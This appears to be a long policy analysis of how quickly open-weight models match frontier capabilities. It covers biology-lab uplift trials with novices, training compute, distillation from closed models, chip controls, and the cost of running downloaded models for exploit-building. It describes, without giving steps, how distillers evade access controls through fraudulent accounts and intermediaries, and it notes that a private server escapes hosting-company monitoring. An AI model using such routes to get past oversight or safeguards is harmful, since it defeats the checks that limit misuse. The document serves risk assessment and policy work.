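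Chatbots still matter because they can make specialised tools easier to use. SecureBio's ABLE test has nine tasks in which a chatbot plans a protein-design project, chooses suitable tools and operates some of them. GPT-5.5 showed a strong understanding of the tools but refused most of the tasks, though some refusals contained parts of the answer. An open-weight chatbot with similar skill and fewer refusals would let more people use biological models that are already public. The time open-weight chatbots take to catch up therefore affects when non-specialists could operate these tools, but the tools may have been available for years by then.

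## Laboratory skill and trials with human beginners

A person can fail to carry out a laboratory procedure even when a chatbot has explained it correctly. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit know-how, the skill that people learn by doing. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish three kinds: expert judgement that could be written down but usually hasn't been, physical skill such as handling small volumes of liquid accurately, and know-how spread across a group whose members each know part of how to do a job.

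If the main barrier to making biological weapons is a lack of tacit know-how, an open-weight model could match frontier models on every written test without making an attack much more likely.

### The historical argument and the reply to it

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the best-known case for this barrier in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She studied the Soviet and American weapons programmes, among others, and argued that materials and written instructions were never enough. Both programmes had money, equipment and trained scientists, but still needed years to turn laboratory results into something dependable. Skills passed slowly between teams, and secrecy slowed this further by keeping specialists from talking to each other.

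Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, fits her argument. The group had plenty of money and members with graduate degrees in science, but its attempts at biological weapons caused no known deaths.

These cases are few, and they come from a time before chatbots and before commercial suppliers took over much routine laboratory work. The state programmes also wanted large, reliable arsenals, and a small group with more modest aims might need less skill.

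Jia and her co-authors at SecureBio object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner learns basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience gives little protection.

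The estimates draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but they are not measurements. The most important claim, about the simplest route, is hard to check in public because the evidence for it would be hazardous. Jia and colleagues also note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022. Basic laboratory skills are therefore common, although most of those students had teachers.

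A chatbot might now take the teacher's place. It can answer questions at every step and suggest what went wrong from a photograph of a failed experiment. The best models already beat expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions. Whether chatbots lower the skill barrier depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet.

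### A trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest laboratory test of uplift, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and frontier models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

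Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to find a suitable procedure and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

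Three core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The researchers chose a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The table shows the percentage of each group that succeeded.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82 | 78 |
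| Cell culture (core) | 69 | 55 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16 | 18 |
| Virus production (core) | 18 | 12 |
| RNA quantification (extra) | 10 | 7 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 |

The researchers' main measure, chosen before the trial, was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with access to models completed all three, and so did five people without access. The group with access did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, and its members succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

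### What nine completions can rule out

The main comparison has a P value of 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, the group with models would have done at least this well about 76% of the time by chance. This is not the probability that the models are useless. With only nine completions in total, two more successes would have put the group with models ahead.

People with models completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as people without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, that interval corresponds to rates of about 1.6% to 17% with models. The result is therefore compatible with models more than doubling a beginner's chance of finishing or cutting it by three quarters. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting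 a tripling. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks proved much harder than expected.

The trial gives firmer evidence about how often beginners succeed at all. Four completions among 77 people correspond to a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%. Mid-2025 models therefore fell well short of enabling a quarter of beginners to finish under these conditions, though many experts had expected them to. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

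After the trial, Hong and her co-authors combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave an estimated 1.42-fold gain in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main comparison by coincidence.) The estimated probability of some gain is 85.5%. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but a fivefold gain on a typical task would be very hard to reconcile with the data.

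Modest gains can multiply over several tasks. If three tasks were independent and models made success at each 1.42 times as likely, success at all three would be 1.42³, or about 2.9, times as likely. But success in this trial does not seem to have been independent. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had finished the core tasks. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about 3% of the group with models and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual rates were higher, which suggests that a few capable people tended to succeed at everything. Aptitude and persistence may have mattered more than access to a model. If so, the average result across volunteers is weak evidence about an unusually able and determined beginner.

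The forecasters treated the result as mildly reassuring. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the result. If a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with models and 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%.

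### Why the models helped so little

The results suggest that missing hand skills are not the whole explanation. If they were, models should have helped least with the most hands-on work, but their clearest benefit was in cell culture, which requires sterile handling and recognizing whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group also learned cell culture without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. The models brought no visible benefit in molecular cloning, where part of the difficulty is planning at a computer.

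*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks to see where cloning had gone wrong. Bad planning, often on a model's advice, accounted for much of what had looked like poor hand skills. In the group with models, the original analysis credited 56 people with requesting the correct materials, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Many had requested correct and incorrect materials together and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

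The 41% rate may be too high for beginners in general, because people who plan well are probably also careful at the bench. But if all 60 people who requested materials had planned correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task, twice as many as did. The completion rate for the whole workflow could also have risen, but to no more than 18%, the share of the group that succeeded at virus production.

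The way participants used the models may also have limited their results. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though that is the obvious way to get advice about something that looks wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture than those who used them less.

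A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States adds little quantitative evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees without laboratory experience a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, its users would still have at least three of the four successes about 26% of the time by chance. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, and the published totals for the second attempt don't add up.

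The pilot's observations are more useful. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could see and speak, kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. o1 seemed to fix this, but its answers were so detailed that they slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future trials focus on how models help or hinder people, because such trials will rarely be large enough to support firm statistical conclusions.

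### Larger gains at the computer

Beginners gain far more from models when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners eight sets of difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The study, from the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, used models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them.

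Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times. The published summary describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' average.

In one of the eight sets, people with models did no better than people without (53% and 58%). Everyone attempting it had received the key scientific paper in advance. In the other sets, then, the models may have helped mainly by finding and interpreting information, which is less useful once someone has the right document. This evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

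Models working alone often beat the beginners who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while people using models scored 25%. Participants sometimes overruled good advice or failed to ask for it. Someone with more practice using chatbots might get more out of the same model.

Zhang and colleagues found bigger gains than earlier trials based on written plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that OpenAI found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4 among 100 participants, and that the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without a model. Newer models are one likely reason for the bigger gains, but the tasks and scoring also differed.

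Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* summarises UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025. Non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute also reported that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. This is evidence of uplift only if similar people do worse without a model, and in the Active Site trial 55% of the internet group mastered cell culture without one.

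Hand skills are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the 3.5-fold gain on screen and the 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory, because the two trials had different participants, tasks and measures of success. Laboratory work also includes computer steps, and bad advice at one of them can spoil weeks of competent bench work.

### Whether skilled users matter more

People with some training can ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore expects people with university-level biology to gain more from AI than complete beginners. Experts already know their own field, so they would mostly gain speed and help with neighbouring fields. Organised groups can combine a model's advice with skills and equipment that a lone amateur lacks. A state programme may gain little relative to what it can already do, but the resulting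 harm could be greater.

Written tasks provide some evidence for the same conclusion. Half of OpenAI's participants had doctorates. Their accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.25 for the students, though neither gain was significant. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 for their plans with AI and 0.37 without, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

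A skilled user can help an AI model choose the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench) gave AI models the records from 20 points in real research projects and asked what to do next. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which came from the laboratories' actual decisions. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Giving such a hint usually takes research experience that a beginner lacks.

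A serious argument for worrying about beginners anyway is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 300 million people, including 200,000 with doctorates in biology, and one person in a million in either group wants to cause mass death. That gives about 300 dangerous beginners and 0.2 dangerous experts. Beginners would then be the greater overall threat if each had more than 1/1,500 of an expert's chance of success.

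The assumption of equal intent is doubtful. Aum Shinrikyo's biological work involved people with scientific training, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior government biodefence researcher. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) described five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. These users were not beginners, though five cases on one company's service can't show how common such use is or whether Claude made a difference.

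Testing skilled users is useful even if the main worry is beginners, because skilled people will probably benefit from a new model first, and a trial with beginners would therefore give a later warning. No laboratory trial as rigorous as Active Site's seems to have tested experienced researchers yet. METR, whose staff include a senior author of Active Site's trial, has called for pilots of such trials. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Experts also differ so much that each might have to do matched tasks with and without a model.

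RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a study of 157 people, with and without AI, designed to measure uplift at different skill levels.

### What level of help has spread

On general tests, open-weight models have since caught up with the models used in the laboratory trial. CAISI, for example, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model the participants could use. The level of ability that has demonstrably spread therefore gave beginners no significant gain in completing the workflow. The trial ran without safety classifiers, which makes its result more relevant to downloaded open-weight models. Still, neither laboratory trial used an open-weight model, and general test scores are an imperfect guide to how well a model can coach someone in the laboratory.

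This is only partly reassuring, because the same generation of models greatly improved beginners' performance on computer-based tasks, and that help has presumably spread too. It would be most useful to someone who already had laboratory skills, or to a group with one skilled member.

The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in the summer of 2026, about a year after the trial began, and no published laboratory trial has tested either with beginners. Rodriguez and colleagues expect future trials to find more uplift. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that these models handle badly worded questions better. The forecasters expected much less change. After seeing the 2025 result, they predicted that the completion rate with models would be 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

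There is only anecdotal evidence on how open-weight models compare as advisers to working biologists. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded several models' reports on one harmless research question. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got 85%, and Claude Opus 5 got 75%. But Kimi K3 also got 75% at the same effort setting as Opus 5, and one expert's marks on one question are too little evidence to rank the models.

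More practice could also change the result. The 39 sessions total 156 hours, or about four full-time weeks, which is at the short end of Jia and her co-authors' estimates for learning to run a procedure. A full-time year would allow about 12 times as much practice. More people in both groups would presumably finish, so the effect on uplift is hard to predict. Models might matter less after a year if they mainly speed up the early stages. Or they might matter more, because the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and people who get further have more chances to finish.

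In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a legal, fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, and they never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Higher success rates in a longer trial would not mean that the same people could set up their own laboratory.

Automation might eventually reduce the need for hand skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that a robot running programs written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly, and that another system grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Developers have begun to test for this. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. For now, someone still has to obtain the robots and keep them working, so automation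 mostly helps people who already have access to a good laboratory.

Laboratory trials may also be too slow to give warning before a capability spreads. The trial's participants finished on 22 August 2025, but the results came out almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on general tests, so a similar trial of today's best closed model would probably report after an open-weight equivalent was already available. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and puts the cost of the first at $1.9 million. It also says that releasing a model before testing it makes sense only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards afterwards, which rules out open-weight models.

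## Computing power and training methods behind the frontier

How soon followers can match today's best closed model depends on what it takes to train such a model. If dangerous capabilities needed more computing power than followers could ever afford, followers might keep up on general tests without ever acquiring those capabilities.

### How a capability spreads as training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of this problem. A developer's spending, i, buys computing power, and the computing power yields a level of performance, p:

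p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The function f_h gives the computing power that a sum of money buys, and f_a gives the performance that developers can get from that computing power. Both improve over time, f_h because chips get cheaper and f_a because researchers find better training methods.

Any fixed level of performance therefore costs less to reach over time, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys a better model every year, which is called the performance effect. The largest spenders benefit from this too, so they keep reaching new capabilities first, usually including the dangerous ones.

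In this model, an expensive capability spreads late, but it does spread. Suppose the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year (an assumption, not a measurement), and a follower has one-thirtieth of the leader's computing power. A year after the leader gets there, the capability takes a third of the original computing power. It takes a ninth after two years and a twenty-seventh after three, which is still slightly too much for the follower. In general, a follower with 1/R of the leader's computing power has to wait

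ln R / ln g

years, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. With R = 30 and g = 3, the wait is 3.1 years, or about 37 months.

The assumed rate is close to some older figures that Pilz and colleagues cite. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, an improvement of about 3.2-fold a year. Part of that improvement came from cheaper hardware. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a fixed accuracy fell about 2.5-fold a year between 2012 and 2022.

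Progress may have sped up since then. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twice the earlier pace. If training efficiency were also improving at twice the assumed pace, it would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. The table gives the wait in months at each of these rates.

| Follower's share of the leader's computing power | 2.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | Ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
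| One third | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| One tenth | 30 | 25 | 13 |
| One thirtieth | 45 | 37 | 19 |

The leader's later spending doesn't change these waits, because the follower only has to reach a level the leader has already reached. But the follower can shorten them by spending more on computing power. If its computing power doubled and efficiency tripled every year, the 37-month wait would shrink to 23 months.

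The lags researchers have measured are shorter than nearly all of these. Open-weight models took about five months to come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. At the threefold rate, a five-month lag implies that the follower had 63% of the leader's computing power. At the ninefold rate, it implies 40%. scaling01 says American companies have more computing power, data and talent than Chinese ones. If their advantage in computing power is large, followers must be catching up partly by other means.

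Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that each developer spends a constant amount, learns of every improvement at once, and can use only the models it trains itself. They then relax these assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and now publish much less about their methods, which slows followers down. But a released or stolen model lets others skip the cost of training altogether.

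The need for computing power was never much of a barrier to building some specialised tools. Pilz and colleagues report that the protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. The argument that scale limits the spread of dangerous capabilities therefore applies, at most, to general-purpose models.

### GLM-5.3's unchanged base model

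GLM-5.3 is a useful test of that argument because it became much better at building exploits without a new base model. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for the model on the sharing platform Hugging Face, states that "every gain comes from post-training".

Zeng, Lv and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5* that the base of an earlier model in the series was trained on 27 trillion tokens. Z.ai did not repeat that stage for GLM-5.3. According to eWeek, its gains came from more reinforcement learning in artificial practice environments, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

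Size doesn't explain GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many, but was clearly worse at it. Among these models, how a model was trained mattered more than its size.

This is strong evidence against the claim that followers cannot afford the scale needed for dangerous cyber skills, but scale still matters. Z.ai needed a base model of about 750 billion parameters, and few organisations can train one. It also hasn't said how much computing power the post-training took, which could be a lot, since reinforcement learning requires a model to make a very large number of attempts. GLM-5.3 also finished fewer exploits than Mythos Preview, and closing that gap might take a bigger base model.

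### Whether the cyber skill was an accident

Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as post-training grew. But Axios reported that the company specifically trained the model to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

Both accounts could be true. Z.ai may have set out to improve flaw-finding and been surprised by how much exploit-building also improved. That would fit its statement that the largest gains came in the later stages of exploitation.

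Z.ai's other scores suggest that the gain in exploit-building had a partly general cause. Between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the odds of success rose about 3.7-fold on ExploitBench. They also rose substantially on tests of harmless practical work, by 2.6-fold on AutomationBench and 2.4-fold on DeepSWE, which tests software engineering. They rose only 1.4-fold on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning. Constellation Research quotes Z.ai as saying that it had moved its practice tasks away from coding exercises and towards "real units of expert work". A model that learns to finish such work should also get better at exploits that take many steps.

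Forecasts depend on whether a model's cyber skill is a by-product of general training or comes from training on cyber tasks, because followers would acquire a by-product whether or not they wanted it. A developer could separate the two causes by post-training two copies of the same base model, one with cyber tasks and one without, and comparing the exploits they write.

### Learning from the leaders' models

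Followers can also learn from closed models through distillation. The follower sends a stronger model a large number of prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer in a similar way. This spares it much of the leader's trial and error. scaling01 also counts using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers as distillation. The technique is ordinary, but *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, objects to companies that use deception or evade access controls to copy a competitor.

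There are many reports that Chinese developers do this. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese companies had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Lawfare. It later attributed another 28.8 million to operators linked to Alibaba. By September it was reporting nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it linked to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

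Also in September, three American security agencies named those three companies along with DeepSeek, MiniMax and StepFun. According to MeriTalk, the agencies found that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

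The accusers are American companies and their government, which have an interest in the matter, and outsiders cannot verify the counts. Followers still very likely use distillation, but how much it helps them is much less clear.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained from distillation. SCSP lists at least 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek, yet Moonshot and DeepSeek have more often had the leading open-weight model. The exchanges also contain little text compared with what a base model needs. If 200 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 200 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 27 trillion that Z.ai used for GLM-5. So distillation can't replace training a base model. It probably helps most in post-training, where a small set of good examples can change a model's behaviour considerably.

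The timing also suggests that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese models narrowed the gap. On SCSP's approximate reading of the Epoch index, the distance between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before most of the activity the agencies describe. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering. Another explanation, from scaling01, is that catching up is easier than leading because followers can see from the frontier which direction to take.

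The most useful estimate of how much distillation helps comes from DeepSeek, which trails the frontier. According to The News International, its researchers calculated in October 2026 that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they lost distillation entirely. By that estimate, distillation shortens the lag by three to six months. The estimate is secondhand and nobody has tested it, but the researchers know how DeepSeek trains its models, which outside analysts do not.

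### Whether filters keep dangerous skills from being copied

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly at building exploits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so those outputs would have contained plenty of programming but little exploit-building. Kimi K3 could then have learned Claude's general skills but not the ones the filters block.

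If this is right, filters on a closed model both stop its own users from misusing it and keep dangerous skills out of the models that followers build from its answers. Followers should therefore lag further behind in those skills than in general capability.

The mechanism is plausible, but other results for Kimi K3 fit it less well. scaling01 reports that the model also did poorly on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, where it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Cyber filters don't block mathematics, so they don't explain that result. Kimi K3 did comparatively well in the simulated network attack, even though filters on attack requests should have deprived it of examples there too. It is at least as likely that Moonshot hadn't concentrated on exploits. None of the 35 benchmarks it published with the model was about cybersecurity.

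GLM-5.3 counts against the broader conclusion that filters will hold followers back. Z.ai was also among the companies accused of distillation and faced the same filters, yet its model learned to build working exploits. Z.ai could not have bought access to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic offered that model only to selected partners. But a computer can check whether an exploit works, so a model can learn through practice without a stronger model to copy.

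GLM-5.3 suggests that a determined follower can get exploit-building skill without relying on filtered answers, even if the narrower claim that such answers carry little of it is right. Filters may still have slowed Z.ai somewhat by forcing it to do the training for that skill itself.

They could matter more in biology. A computer cannot confirm that laboratory advice works, so a developer trying to catch up has fewer ways to replace a stronger model's answers with training on automatically checked practice problems. This is only an inference from how the training works, and the biology scores of open and closed models are too hard to compare to test it.

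### Chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it eased some of those restrictions in January 2026. The Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began to consider applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

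Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries. In May, BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but it didn't require legitimate data centres to stop existing services.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further by requiring exporters to obtain a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The News International puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments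 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

At the threshold, 750 H100s can perform at most about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. If training achieved 40% of that speed, they would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, fewer than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A cluster of this size is therefore far too small to train a new frontier base model, though it could still do some post-training.

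Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International reports that Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in an Indonesian data centre.

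Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If a developer released a model every 12 months instead of every six, its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three, adding three months to the lag. Scarcer computing power would probably also make each model weaker. But other developers' releases would fill some of the gaps, so the lag of the best open-weight model should grow by less than Moonshot's.

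Z.ai's plans show both the pressure and a possible way around it. The company had intended to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but The Business Times' sources say the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

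Chip controls will therefore probably delay new base models more than they delay new skills in existing ones, such as GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits. The controls also do nothing about weights that are already public.

### Limits on distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at detecting and blocking distillation, which one of The Business Times' sources says partly explains GLM-5.5's delay. But followers can get around the blocks. SCSP describes intermediaries, known as transfer stations, that forward requests to American models and hide their origin. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers it easier to stop direct campaigns than to stop followers from buying other people's conversations with the models. Followers can also keep using the answers they have already collected.

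DeepSeek's estimate of nine months and Moonshot's expectation of yearly releases are the best available indications of how much the lag might grow. They shouldn't be added together, because one is a lag and the other is the interval between releases. Both companies may also have commercial or political reasons to skew their forecasts.

Past lags also depended on leaders continuing to offer models that followers could learn from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States, such as smuggled chips and answers distilled from American models. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Followers would have more time to catch up with existing models but no stronger ones to copy. A lag measured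 while both sides are moving quickly therefore doesn't show how far followers could get on their own.

### Followers that only download

Only a few companies have to solve these training problems. scaling01 compares only the United States and China because the best models come from there, and thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have come from a few developers, mainly Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China. The American ones include Amazon and Reflection AI.

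Most other states, and nearly all smaller groups, can follow the frontier only by downloading one of these models. They need hardware to run it, but they don't have to train it, so the waits in the table don't apply to them. They are as far behind the frontier as the best model with published weights. A state with a thirtieth of the leader's computing power could therefore have a dangerous capability after five months instead of three years.

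How long most of the world lags behind the frontier also depends on whether a few companies publish their models' weights. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights to itself, it would still have had a model that could build exploits, but everyone else would have had to wait for another developer to release one. When several developers can train such a model, only one of them has to publish its weights for everyone to have access.

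## What someone who downloads a model must add

A model's weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips and connects them to software that lets the model act. The user may also want to train the model further. If these steps required rare skills or a lot of money, publishing a model's weights would give few people a usable dangerous capability.

### The cost of running a model

The cheapest option is to run the model on a personal computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. The lag in practical use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

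That comparison used general tests, so it doesn't show that a model of this size can build exploits. The open-weight models that did best on dangerous tasks in 2026 are far larger. GLM-5.2's weights alone would fill the memory of more than 20 such cards. According to Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing power, GLM-5.2 needs a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and Kimi K3 needs eight of the newer B300s.

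A small company and many individuals can afford to rent such a server. GMI Cloud advertises H200s at $2.60 an hour each, so eight cost about $21 an hour, or $3,500 a week. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 similarly, by downloading the weights and running them on cloud servers.

Many users don't need a server, because hosting companies run open-weight models and charge by the token. At list prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The GLM-5.2 price is about half that of Opus 4.6. Actual costs may differ, since AISI didn't run the open-weight models through their developers' own services. Renting the eight-chip server for about two hours would also cost $46, so a hosting company is probably cheaper for someone running one attack at a time. For an attacker, the main advantage of a private server is that no hosting company can monitor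 the requests.

A low price per token saves less money if the model uses more tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI agents on hacking puzzles and on investigations of security incidents. In the investigations, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. At the prices above, DeepSeek V4 Pro would still cost about a seventh as much as Opus 4.6 if it used ten times as many tokens.

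These costs are also likely to fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped 5- to 10-fold a year. If that also holds for cyberattacks, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year. Computing costs would then stop few serious attackers, though they could still limit how many targets someone attacked at once.

### Software that lets the model act

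A language model only produces text. To operate a computer, it needs agent software, which runs the model's commands, returns the results and prompts it to continue. Good agent software is free. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the standard agent in Inspect, a public testing toolkit from UK AISI, making small changes for ExploitBench. The model matched Opus 4.6 in overall cyber ability.

The settings can matter more than the choice of software. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. In a more extreme case, the wrong settings made GLM-5.3 look almost harmless in the Japanese institute's first ExploitBench run. Correcting such a problem doesn't take expertise in cyberattacks, but the user has to notice it, and someone with little experience might conclude that the model is weak.

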